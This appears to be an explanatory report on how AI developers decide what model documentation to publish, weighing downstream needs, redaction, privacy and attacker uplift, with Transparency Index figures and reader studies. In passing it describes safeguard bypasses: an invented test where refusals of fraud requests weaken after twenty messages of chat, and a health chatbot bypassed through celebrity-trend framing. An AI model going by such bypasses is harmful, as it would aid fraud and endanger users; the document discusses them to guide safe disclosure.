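# How to decide what AI model documentation to release: downstream use, required information, redaction and attacker uplift

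## What model documentation contains and who receives it

Model documentation is the written record of how a developer built an artificial intelligence (AI) model, what the model is for, how it performed in tests, where it fails and how the developer maintains it. Developers often publish part of this record. Many release a model with a short document called a model card. It summarises the model's capabilities, ethical considerations, performance and limitations, according to the *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, a European standards body. A system card covers the model, its safeguards (measures meant to prevent misuse) and the software around it. The rest of the record, such as training logs and full test transcripts, stays with the developer or goes to particular customers, testers and authorities.

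Developers have to decide who receives each detail of a model's documentation. Publishing details helps people use the model well and lets outsiders check the developer's claims about it, but it can also expose personal data and trade secrets. *Suggested Documentation Sections for Models*, a guide from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, also warns that malicious actors might use disclosed details to attack the system.

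### An example

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose chatbot model. Its documentation might include these three entries, all invented:

- Training-data source: 1.2 million posts from a public forum on home repairs. The company's crawler collected them between 3 and 9 March 2026, and staff then removed the usernames.
- Test result: testers sent 500 requests for help with fraud. The model refused 96% of them when the request came in the first message, and 81% when it came after twenty messages of ordinary conversation.
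- Safeguard: the company trained the model to refuse requests for help with fraud, and a separate filter checks each answer before the user sees it.

Different readers want different things from these lines. The address and collection date of the forum matter most if someone later reports data poisoning, the planting of corrupted material where a developer is likely to collect it. ETSI's guide recommends that developers log both, because without them nobody can tell whether the bad material went into the model. A firm that builds a customer-service tool on the model will care more about the test result, because its conversations run long and it may need to add its own check. A fraudster could use the same result to learn to chat for twenty messages before trying to misuse the model.

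The safeguard entry includes information from both kinds of card. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, so it belongs in a model card. A reader would look for the filter in a system card because it is separate software.

### The supply chain and its readers

A model often passes through several parties before anyone uses it. The developer trains it. A model host stores it and lets others download or query it. An adapter trains it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. An application builder puts it inside a product, a deployer runs that product in a setting such as a hospital or bank, and an end user types questions into it. Everyone after the developer is a downstream actor, and one company can fill several of these roles. European Standard EN 304 223 (ETSI, 2025) uses a coarser scheme in which a "Developer" is anyone who creates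 or adapts a model and a "System Operator" is anyone who embeds or deploys one.

How much a downstream actor can learn about a model without documentation depends on how the developer releases it. With an open model, the actor has the parameters (weights) and can examine and modify them. Closed models usually sit behind an interface that, as Partnership on AI points out, lets the provider control and monitor use. Downstream developers can still prompt these models and sometimes fine-tune them in ways that bypass safety measures. *AI Supply Chains (2025)* examines how limited access affects a firm that must explain each of its predictions. The firm cannot probe the upstream model as it would its own, so it bases its explanation on those produced by the providers in between. The result becomes less trustworthy as it passes down the chain, which is the same route that documentation takes.

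EN 304 223 requires developers to document their system design and maintenance plans ("shall"), but it only recommends that they make this documentation available to downstream operators and share test findings with them ("should"). If a developer cannot resolve a security threat, the standard requires the developer to tell operators and operators to tell end users.

People may still use a model that has little documentation. ETSI's guide gives the example of a vendor of fraud-detection software that finds a model on a public hub with fewer false alarms than any rival. The vendor adopts it even though it has no model card and its developer cannot supply more details. The vendor, which knows less about the model than the developer does, then has to make up for the missing documentation. Under the standard, it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risks, put mitigating controls in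 place and share the justification with its users. In the guide's example, it also scans the model for hidden attacks and starts with low-risk cases.

Gaps in model documentation are common. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness (2026)* examined the AI bills of materials for models on Hugging Face, a widely used model host. These are machine-readable inventories of what a model consists of and where its parts came from. The inventories were valid files, but their information was incomplete, including on limitations, safety risks and intended use. When a developer withholds a detail on purpose, a reader may therefore not be able to tell whether it was withheld or never documented.

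Some readers are outside the chain. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, lists policymakers and researchers who use documentation to hold companies to account, alongside the deployers and users who need to understand a system's risks (CDT, 2024). It also lists the developer's own staff, such as the compliance team that has to approve a new use. Independent evaluators use documentation to test the model, and regulators use it to enforce rules.

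Regulators can be the easiest readers to write for. *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services (2019)* includes interviews with specialists in financial services, where dedicated teams write about 100 pages on a model for regulators whose assessment criteria they know in advance. Outside finance and human resources, developers in the study were often unsure who would read their documentation and reported difficulty knowing what those readers would need.

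### Disclosure levels

For each item of documentation, a developer chooses a disclosure level, which specifies how much detail to release, who receives it and when. The table shows four possible levels for the invented test result.

| Level | Detail | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | "The model refuses less reliably in long conversations." | Anyone | On the day of release |
| Customers | Both refusal rates, with advice to add a check on long conversations | Application builders and deployers under contract | Two weeks before release |
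| Evaluators and regulators | The test method, and the rates for each type of fraud | Outside testers bound to confidentiality; an authority that asks | During testing, or on request |
| Internal | All 500 requests and the full transcripts, including the conversations that got past the safeguard | The developer's safety and security staff | From the day of the test |

The recipient, the timing and the level of detail can each change independently. The company could publish the full transcripts once it has repaired the weakness, which changes who receives them and when, but not how detailed they are. It could also publish the two refusal rates on release day. Because a level applies to an item rather than a whole document, one document can mix levels. For example, the company might publicly identify the forum in the training data, including its address, but keep the transcripts internal. Giving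 different groups different versions of the same documentation is known as tiered access.

European law already fixes some of these settings. *AI Act for the Working Programmer (2024)* explains that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep a non-public technical file and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for such models. The provider must give a different set of information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must also publish a summary of the training data that lists the main collections and describes the other sources in prose. The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models unless those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law leaves the provider considerable room to decide how much detail to give, especially in what it publishes.

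### The NIST draft

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft standard for the public part of the record, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1, edited by Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). NIST calls it a "zero draft", meaning a thorough preliminary proposal that a standards body can take up and rework. NIST plans to submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI standards. If both accept it, the text enters the usual consensus process, in which NIST expects to be one participant among many.

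Use of the draft is voluntary, as use of any standard developed from it would be. The word "shall" in the draft marks what an organisation must do to claim conformity, and creates no legal duty. Only one of the eight top-level fields in the basic template for models is mandatory, the one that identifies the model. The comment period ended on 16 September 2026, and NIST said it would use the comments in a "subsequent (possibly final) revision". No such revision appears to have been published by early December 2026.

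The draft covers the model in a narrow sense, meaning its architecture and parameters. Its template has a place for the refusal training in the example but not for the filter. Amironesei and Dunietz leave out the components around a model, reasoning that practice in documenting whole systems is less mature. CDT had urged NIST at the outline stage to give clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Someone who wants to get past the safeguards has as much reason to study the filter as the refusal training, but a developer deciding what to disclose about the filter will find little in the draft that deals with it directly.

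Two of the qualities that Amironesei and Dunietz ask of public documentation, informativeness and judiciousness, are in tension. An informative document is as extensive and detailed as its purpose demands, with attention to what the audience will want to act on. A judicious document includes only information that is relevant and useful to the public and appropriate for public disclosure.

Judiciousness is a reason to leave out details that are irrelevant or inappropriate. Irrelevant details make it harder for readers to find what they need, but better layout or a separate technical annex can often fix this. Inappropriate details can reveal private or proprietary information, break the law or make an attack easier. Better layout doesn't solve this problem, because some readers need the same details that others would abuse.

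Amironesei and Dunietz recognise this. Their main example is about privacy. Someone considering a model that processes personal information would benefit from extensive details of its training data, but some of those details could reveal sensitive facts about the people in the data. They add that some information is useful to both legitimate readers and attackers, so releasing it "can require careful judgment". Elsewhere they give evaluation results as an example of such information, and the company faces this problem with its 96% and 81% results.

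The draft does not explain how to make these trade-offs, beyond saying that organisations should make them "based on their context and organizational objectives". Two developers with identical test results could therefore publish very different amounts and both conform. The draft expects public documentation to be less comprehensive than what customers, partners, regulators or internal staff receive, particularly where the information is sensitive. This gives the order of the rows in the table above, but the draft does not specify what each row should contain.

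### Four methods for setting a level

Four methods can give a developer some evidence for that judgement. It can study how downstream actors use documentation in practice, to learn which details they act on. It can work out what information each use requires by identifying the decision a reader has to make and what they must know to make it. It can prepare a summary version, which restates the findings in less detail, or a redacted version, which removes specified details and marks the gaps. Finally, it can model how much a disclosed detail would help an attacker, starting with a threat profile that describes the attacker, the harmful task, how the attacker would use the model or document, and the resulting harm.

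Attacker uplift is how much a disclosure raises an attacker's chance of success or lowers the cost of an attack, compared with what the attacker could do without it. Research on uplift more often concerns help from the AI system itself. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for which the agency requested public comment on 24 November, is about that kind of uplift ("SI" is the term NIST now uses for AI). Uplift from documents about the system is separate, and a harmless-looking model could still have documentation that shows an attacker how to turn off its safeguards.

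ETSI's documentation provisions contain parts of these four methods but don't present them together as a way to choose disclosure levels. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the specification TS 104 223 from which the European Standard was developed, tells developers to model threats and recommends that they share test findings with operators. The companion guide, TR 104 128, suggests that the maker of an open model publish a summary of its security findings and send more detailed reports to customers on request. The threat modelling in both documents covers attacks on the AI system but has no step for assessing what a published detail would add to those attacks.

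## Two presumptions: publish unless harmful, or release only what is needed

A developer often knows little about what effect releasing a piece of documentation would have. Suppose no customer has asked for the dates on which the invented company's crawler collected forum posts, and nobody at the company can think how a criminal would use them. Someone who presumes in favour of publication would publish the dates because nobody has identified a harm, while someone who favours releasing only what readers need would keep them internal because nobody has identified a use.

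The first presumption requires the developer to justify withholding a detail, while the second requires whoever wants it released to show what it is for. When the evidence is good, both usually lead to the same decision, such as publishing the model's licence or withholding a forum user's home address. They lead to different decisions when evidence is thin, or when a detail is both useful and risky to release, as the 96% and 81% refusal rates are. Few organisations hold purely to either presumption. The NIST draft has elements of both, since informativeness favours publishing more and judiciousness means that each public detail should be useful.

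### The case for publishing by default

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, argues for public disclosure in several areas, including training data, safety practices and testing before release. Its reasoning is that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm, partly because governments have limited resources. A developer that sends its test results only to a regulator and a dozen chosen evaluators may leave out the journalist who would have spotted something wrong with them, because it can't identify that person in advance.

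Outside testers also have advantages over a developer's own staff. Bommasani and colleagues point out that thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, and that they have more varied backgrounds than the developer's team and no commercial tie to the developer. They need access to the model more than they need documents, but they can learn from a published test method what the developer has already tried.

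The report supports its argument about accountability with two cases from older industries, in which the firms that knew most about a harm also had the most to lose by admitting it. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the danger of smoking, while privately funding research that confirmed it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming accurately, but the company publicly called such projections speculative.

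These cases support publishing findings about harm. They are weaker support for publishing details that could double as instructions, because nobody could have used the tobacco companies' research to make cigarettes deadlier. Bommasani and colleagues also accept that publication isn't enough by itself. They ask for independent verification too, because tobacco companies confused the public about evidence that was already available.

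Some details become useful only when several developers publish them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares what two companies spent on their models. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer, which sells models to businesses, put its own cost at $7–8 million, including about $6 million for computing. The two companies evidently divide their money very differently, and outsiders would struggle to estimate either company's costs. Before Writer published its figures, a reader might have found it hard to show a need for IBM's.

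Other details serve readers the developer never had in mind. Bommasani and colleagues list four reasons to want to know where training data came from: an exclusive licence may shut out competitors, the data may contain images of child sexual abuse, an attacker may have poisoned it, or the developer may have used it without the owner's consent. A company that records its sources only in case of poisoning also helps copyright owners. Developers interviewed in 2019 were often unsure who would read their documentation. If developers release only what they think readers need, they leave out the readers they didn't think of, who may not know enough to ask.

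There is less evidence that publication delivers these benefits. CDT found mixed empirical support for the ways documentation is supposed to improve governance, such as by informing stakeholders and prompting developers to reflect. Bommasani and colleagues say the effects of transparency are diffuse, indirect and often hard to measure. They also accept that security and competition can be reasons against transparency, and that disclosure to a government agency or a certified auditor may sometimes be better than publication.

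### The case for releasing by need

A developer can publish a withheld detail later but can't reliably withdraw a published one. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it had used to train its main model (6 × 10²³ operations) and how much energy (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours). It disclosed neither figure for its 2025 model. Wan and colleagues reprint the old figures in their 2025 paper, so AI21 could do little to withdraw them even if it wanted to.

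This asymmetry is a reason to wait when a developer is unsure whether a detail is dangerous. If the developer waits a month, readers lose a month of the benefit, but a detail published by mistake may cause harm for as long as it stays useful to attackers. Waiting only helps, though, if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime, for instance by finishing a repair. Withholding can also cause permanent losses, as it did for smokers who died before the companies' research came out.

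Partnership on AI supports thorough documentation and doesn't argue for releasing as little as possible. But its guidance starts from the reader, and it contains several of the other reasons for releasing only what is needed, including overload. It warns that disclosures for ordinary users could become as cumbersome as terms of service, which can end up protecting institutions without informing anyone. It suggests that a non-technical page may suit the average consumer, though not a policymaker who has to audit a high-stakes use. It also worries that a company could hide key information by disclosing a large volume of less important material. A developer that published everything could do this unintentionally.

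Better layout can reduce overload, but it can't protect privacy. If the invented company publishes the forum's address and the collection dates, anyone who gets the model to repeat a sentence from its training data can search the forum for that sentence and find the person who wrote it. This would expose the usernames that staff removed, even though none of the published details contains one. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), an earlier stage of the AI 300-1 draft, lists privacy among the legal obligations that documentation can help a developer meet or cause it to breach.

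Combining published details can also expose trade secrets. Partnership on AI notes that specifications make it easier for others to reverse-engineer a closed model. Google told Wan and colleagues that it would not disclose how much computation it had used because a competitor could combine that figure with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data to work out Google's approach. If this is right, a developer has to judge each detail partly by what it adds to everything already public, including what others have published about the model.

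The security argument concerns tests in particular. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation* says that disclosing the details of an evaluation makes a system easier for malicious actors to manipulate. It cites Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If a bank revealed exactly which factors its lending model uses, applicants could change those factors without becoming any more likely to repay. The page adds that some activists hack systems to expose how those systems mistreat vulnerable groups, so easier hacking can be good or bad depending on one's perspective. It recommends careful thought before releasing information about how a system responds to malicious inputs, but gives no criterion for deciding.

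Business groups have supported such exceptions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) hosts a comment welcoming the exceptions in NIST's outline for security, privacy and proprietary information.

### Publishing the design and restricting the exploits

In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at Red Hat, which sells open-source software, propose a position between the two that they summarise as "open design and closed exploit details". A developer would publish its system's design, evaluation methods, governance and hazards in general terms. It would share precise attack paths and the triggers of its defences only with trusted recipients. This would restrict details such as the prompts testers used to attack the system, the thresholds at which filters act, and recipes for getting past a safeguard.

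Their main argument is an analogy with open-source software, where they say openness led people to find and fix flaws faster. Even if this doesn't hold for AI models, the proposal has two practical advantages. It divides information by kind, so a developer doesn't have to argue about every item from the beginning. It also lets the public know that a restricted detail exists, because each known hazard would get an identifier, such as ASH-2025-0023, that would stay in the public record along with the fix.

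The paper gives an invented example in which users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer strengthens a filter and changes the chatbot's standing instructions. It then publishes a new system card that describes the hazard as a bypass through "social/pop-culture framing" and lists the safeguards that changed. The developer keeps the incident report internal.

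An attacker who reads that card learns roughly what the trick was. This seems acceptable because the developer has already fixed the problem, so the card is mostly useful to people checking the fix. Before the fix, the same few words would have been close to instructions for an attack. Whether a detail counts as a general hazard or an exploit therefore depends on when it is released as well as on what kind of detail it is.

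The invented company would have trouble classifying its own test result. "The model refuses less reliably in long conversations" is a general hazard. The list of 500 requests is an exploit detail. The two refusal rates could be either, because both outside reviewers and fraudsters can use them.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues are more willing to publish when the objection is commercial. They accept that a unique, carefully selected dataset can deserve protection, but say the industry classifies too much data as secret when most of it comes from public sources. Some parts of their card, such as the agent design and hosting platform, are optional so that vendors can add detail without having to reveal sensitive intellectual property, which leaves vendors a good deal of choice over what to omit.

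### Who decides what counts as harm

Under either presumption, and under the intermediate position, the developer usually decides whether publication would be harmful or whether a reader's need is real, and it has its own interests in the outcome. Publishing a weak test result may lose it customers or help someone sue it, and keeping training data secret may protect it from competitors and copyright claims. A company may therefore describe a commercial reason as a security reason. It may even do so sincerely, because people readily believe in risks that justify what they already want.

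Outsiders find this difficult to detect because they would need the withheld detail to assess the reason for withholding it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) agrees that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. It also says that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that practice in other industries. A reader of public documents often can't tell whether a company softened or left out a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Auditors with that access could also check whether a company's security reason for withholding something is valid.

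Google gave commercial and security reasons together when it said that the benefit of publishing its computation figures was smaller than the risk of exposing trade secrets "and relatedly, the risk of potential security vulnerabilities through reverse engineering". Both risks may be real, but a reader can't tell whether Google would have withheld the figures for security alone. A developer could make its position easier to judge by saying whether it would still withhold a detail that every competitor already knew.

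Anthropic was plainer and gave an openly commercial reason. For 27 of the 100 items in the Index, it said the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

### Where developers stay silent

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers try to measure what the developers of large general-purpose models tell the public. They assess each company on 100 yes-or-no questions: 34 about the resources used to build its main model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. Two researchers score every answer separately and settle their differences. Companies can dispute the result before publication. A score of 40 means a company disclosed enough to satisfy 40 of the questions.

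The thirteen companies in the most recent edition, from December 2025, averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. These scores describe models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so they don't measure what companies disclose about the models they sell now.

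The averages differ greatly by topic.

| Topic | Average score | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing the Index asked for |
| Usage data | 25% | No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model |
| Computation | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the amount used in the final training run |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release |
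| Safeguards built into the model | 37% | Eight listed them, and three reported how well they work |
| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve reported test results, and two released enough for others to repeat the tests |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | All 13 stated which uses they permit and prohibit |

Companies rarely disclose total usage or the languages in a dataset, though neither seems useful for an attack, which suggests that developers aren't mainly withholding what attackers want. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, that companies treat computing as a competitive advantage because they have invested in it, and that reports about risks could increase their liability. Capability results, by contrast, help to sell the product. The researchers infer these motives from incentives and can't observe them directly. Some of the withholding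 does fit a security explanation. Google, for example, is concerned that disclosing details of training data would make poisoning easier.

Eight companies gave an adequate answer to the question about preventing theft of a model's parameters, which security staff might be expected to refuse. Wan and colleagues report that two of the eight, Google and Anthropic, had cited security when declining to answer other questions. The researchers think a company can answer this one with little or no loss of security. But the answer can be quite general, so this doesn't show that the companies could safely have published the more specific figures they withheld.

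Companies in the same market also made very different choices. IBM met all 34 criteria for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it. That is probably right for dataset sizes and energy use, but less certain for safeguards, since IBM's model was comparatively small, with public parameters, and IBM may have had less to fear from misuse than the makers of the most capable models.

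The Index's average score rose from 37 across ten companies in October 2023 to 58 across fourteen in May 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Much of the rise came because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which companies used to publish new information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted that year agreed to submit one, down from 74%. The fall in the average overstates the loss of transparency because the researchers also made the questions stricter, keeping only nine unchanged and adding 55 new ones.

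Still, some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing, but neither did so in 2025. Meta used to disclose how many processors it had trained on, and now gives the type of processor and the total hours instead. These companies were describing newer models, so each made a new decision to disclose less about the same subject.

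The Index shows what companies publish but can't show whether they should publish more. It gives a disclosure one point however many people use it, and subtracts nothing for risk. It also isn't independent of the California report, which uses the Index's 2024 scores to show where disclosure is lacking. Rishi Bommasani is a lead writer of that report and helps lead the Index.

### Four points of disagreement

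Suppose the invented company's head of customer support wants to publish both refusal rates, and its head of security wants to publish only the sentence about long conversations. They may value openness and safety equally and still disagree, because they expect different consequences from publishing the rates.

They may disagree about who reads the documents. The head of support thinks many small firms build on the model without speaking to the company, so a public page is the only way to reach them. The head of security thinks nearly all builders have a contract and can receive the figures privately. They may also disagree about what those builders need. A builder deciding whether to add a check on long conversations might need the 81% figure, or might only need to know that the problem exists.

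The third disagreement is over whether a reduced version serves these readers. The public sentence might be enough to make a builder add the check, or the builder might take it for an ordinary disclaimer and ignore it, and fraudsters would then use the product. The last disagreement is over how much attackers would gain. Publishing the figures might save a fraudster weeks of trial and error, or only an afternoon.

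The company can use the four methods to investigate these disagreements. If the two managers are still unsure afterwards, they will have to rely on a presumption, and the company can at least record which one it used.

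## Examining how downstream actors use documentation

The invented company's two managers disagree about whether many small firms build on its model without a contract, and neither has checked. To find out who reads its documentation, the company can list the people who might use it, gather evidence of what they do with it, and sort those uses by purpose. It should also record cases where someone consulted the documentation but could not finish a task because the information was missing.

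A developer can't decide how much to disclose from a study of this kind alone, because a detail that customers rely on may also help fraudsters. The study matters most to developers that release only what readers need, because they have to know what that is. Developers that publish by default can still use the results to decide which details to put first and which to keep up to date.

### Listing the actors

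The company can start its list with the supply chain, from model hosts to end users, but that leaves out people who never handle the model. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a Partnership on AI report by Pratt and Tanjaya, also counts suppliers of computing and data, as well as everyone who is affected by a model or can hold its makers to account. This last group includes researchers, regulators, the people an AI system is applied to, and the holders of rights in its training data.

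For the invented company, the people affected include the forum members who wrote the training posts and anyone a fraudster might cheat with the model's help. Few of them will read a model card, but a journalist or consumer group may read it on their behalf. The NIST draft similarly says that a document that releases private information affects the people concerned even if they never see it. The company's list should therefore include people who rely on others to read the documentation.

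The developer of an open model can see less of what downstream actors do than a developer that can monitor use through its own interface. Pratt and Tanjaya give the example of Meta, which has only a limited view of how people use Llama 3 once Hugging Face hosts it. Application builders hold much of the missing data, but privacy rules and competition may prevent them from sharing it. Partnership on AI later reviewed 13 model providers and found that the public knows more than ever about how people use models but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

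Data on how much a model is used doesn't show whether anyone reads its documentation. A firm can send a million requests to a model without anyone there opening the model card, so the company releasing the documentation needs separate evidence of how it is used.

### Asking people what they want

Surveys are an inexpensive way to reach many readers. NVIDIA's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++* reports one in which 90% of the developers who responded agreed that model cards are important and 70% would recommend them as they are. Respondents most wanted information about performance and licensing, followed by ethical considerations. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, cites this vendor survey in support of its own extended card and doesn't give the number of respondents. Respondents could also agree that model cards are important without having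 read one recently.

Developers who write documentation describe less enthusiastic readers. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub, and analysed documents from nine of them. One participant, who makes models for creative writing, said his users often skip the documentation and ask him on Discord what the model does. Another had written about ethical considerations at length but never received any feedback on the section about bias and limitations. A third said people generally called such sections good but unnecessary.

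These are writers' impressions of their readers, and a lack of feedback is weak evidence that nobody reads a section. A bank might read about a model's limitations, decide not to use it and never contact the developer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only people who produce documentation, and they recommend interviewing readers too. Their participants all lived in the United States or the European Union. They had also volunteered for a study of documentation, so they may care about it more than most developers do.

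Some participants did speak as readers. Fourteen of the 17 fine-tune models, which usually means starting from somebody else's model. One complained that model cards made him read "a very long page" when he would rather read something short and experiment with the model. CDT quotes a participant in another study who would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of hard searching. In an interview, such readers can explain whether the page was too long, too technical or missing the answer, while a log of page visits would record only that they left quickly.

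The answers also depend on whom the developer asks. CDT describes a project to design documentation for healthcare data in which machine-learning experts prioritized the dataset's contents, while healthcare experts cared more about who or what had made each diagnosis, where staff had collected the data and whether they had calibrated the equipment. If the invented company interviews only the engineers who connect its model to other software, it may not learn what a bank's fraud team looks for in the documentation.

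### Watching people use a document

A developer can give people a document and a task instead of relying on their own accounts of how they read. CDT's 2024 synthesis includes several such studies. It covered 37 proposed documentation frameworks, only eight of which came with any empirical evidence, and 21 empirical studies (22 in the paper version). CDT explains in the paper that the researchers chose publications for their relevance instead of applying fixed criteria to everything published, so their selection can't show how common a result is.

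In one of the studies, a researcher gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset and asked them to think through the work. Those who also received documentation of the dataset were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting, although the others often recognised the problems when the researcher pressed them. Both groups struggled to work out what to do next. The study was small and concerned data rather than models, but it distinguishes noticing a problem from being able to act on it, which a survey would probably not do. An application builder who reads that the invented model "refuses less reliably in long conversations" might likewise understand the warning but not know what kind of check to add.

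Another study asked non-technical practitioners to assess a model's risks from its documentation, and many misidentified the model's basic purpose. A questionnaire might well have missed this, because readers who misunderstand a document often believe they have understood it.

Observation also has weaknesses. People who know that a researcher is watching may read for longer than they would at work. The researcher also gives them the document, so can't learn whether they would have found it themselves. CDT reports that many practitioners only skim existing documentation before asking for clarification in a meeting. An observed task that forbids questions would exaggerate how much these people depend on the text. Such a task would be more realistic for a small firm that builds on another company's model and has nobody to ask.

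### Using the records people leave behind

Support requests come from people doing real work. If six builders ask the invented company when the model's refusals begin to weaken, the company has good evidence that they want to know and either couldn't find the answer or didn't look. It learns nothing from builders who guessed, gave up or had no support contract. Developers who answer questions on public channels such as Discord can collect those questions too, and may hear from smaller users that way.

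Buyers send procurement questionnaires to suppliers before signing a contract. The questionnaires show what a buyer formally requires, including the requirements of some readers who never write to support, such as lawyers and security staff. But a buyer may copy the questions from a standard form and file the answers unread, so the company should ask the buyer what would have happened if an answer had been different. Questionnaires from buyers who chose another supplier are especially useful, because a study of current customers leaves these firms out.

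Page records show which documents people open and for how long. They could help with the managers' disagreement, because if most visitors to the model card have no customer account, the head of support may be right about the small firms. But those visitors could also be students, competitors or automated programs, so the company would need to ask some of them who they are. A single question on the page about why they came would help, though only some visitors would answer it.

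Download records are available for far more models than any of these, and researchers have used them to study the effect of model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, using data from October 2022. Fewer than half the models on the site had a card, but those that did received 90.5% of the downloads. Cards may attract users, but developers may also be more likely to document models that are already popular, or well-resourced developers may produce both better models and better cards.

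To separate these explanations, the researchers added cards to 42 popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the following week, then compared average weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after. A control group of 92 similar models received no new cards.

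They divided each model's weekly downloads by its average before the change, so that a very popular model would not dominate the result. Then they fitted this equation:

Downloads = β₀ + β₁(treated) + β₂(after) + β₃(treated × after)

"Treated" is 1 for a model that received a card and 0 for a control, and "after" is 1 for the later weeks and 0 for the earlier ones. β₁ is any difference between the groups before the cards were added. β₂ is the change among the controls, which would include any site-wide rise or fall in downloads. β₃ is the extra change among the models with new cards, so it estimates the cards' effect. The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the cards.

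In the batch of 16, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the controls, so there was no sign of an effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday, on 24 November, fell within the three weeks after both uploads. They also note that the sample was small, which seems a better reason for caution.

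Even a clear rise would not show how people used the cards. A longer card might help someone choose the right model, or just make the page look better maintained. The researchers added whole cards, so they could not tell which details mattered.

More recent studies add to the doubts about downloads as a measure. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face, using data from February 2026. The most-downloaded tenth had longer cards, more code examples and more links to code and research papers than the bottom 80%. This is an association, as the researchers did not change any cards to test the effect on downloads. They also excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed more than 90% of the models left after earlier filters. The pattern may not hold for every kind of documentation. *Current Model Cards Are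 Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful link between downloads and the depth of documentation about governance among the 500 most-downloaded models.

Wu and colleagues also explain that download counts include automated retrievals by software, so one person's decision to use a model can produce many downloads. The correlation between models' rankings by downloads and by likes was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

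A download also doesn't show that somebody made an informed choice. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) tested 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text, such as positive or negative. It found that the popular models did not necessarily perform better, and that about 88% of the developers overstated performance in their model cards. Some people may have chosen a worse model because they read its card before downloading.

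### Sorting the uses and recording failures

Once the company has some evidence, it can sort the uses by what the reader was trying to do. Amironesei and Dunietz distinguish between finding a model, judging whether it is suitable and building on it. CDT adds checking whether a planned use complies with the law and an organisation's own policies. The company needs finer categories, because a reader choosing between models and one dealing with an attack may want different details at different times. The table gives six categories, with an invented example of a failure for each.

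| Use | What the reader was doing | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | A bank was comparing three chatbots | It could not tell whether the fraud tests covered Spanish, and chose a competitor |
| Integrating it | A builder was connecting the model to its booking software | It could not find the maximum length of a conversation, and lost two days to trial and error |
| Configuring safeguards | A builder was adding a check on long conversations | It did not know when refusals weaken, and guessed ten messages |
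| Monitoring | A deployer was reviewing a month of conversations | It had no published refusal rate to compare with its own |
| Legal compliance | An insurer's lawyers were reviewing the training data | They could not establish who held the rights to the forum posts, and delayed approval |
| Incident response | A host heard that someone had planted false posts on the forum | It could not find the collection dates, and suspended the model as a precaution |

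For each failure, the company should record who was affected, how it affected them and how the company found out. It should also check whether it had the information they needed. The conversation limit might have been on a page the builder never found, in which case a link would solve the problem. If nobody tested the model in Spanish, the company has nothing to disclose until someone does. The company did have the collection dates, but withheld them because nobody had identified a use for them. Only failures caused by withholding information are a reason to reconsider a disclosure level.

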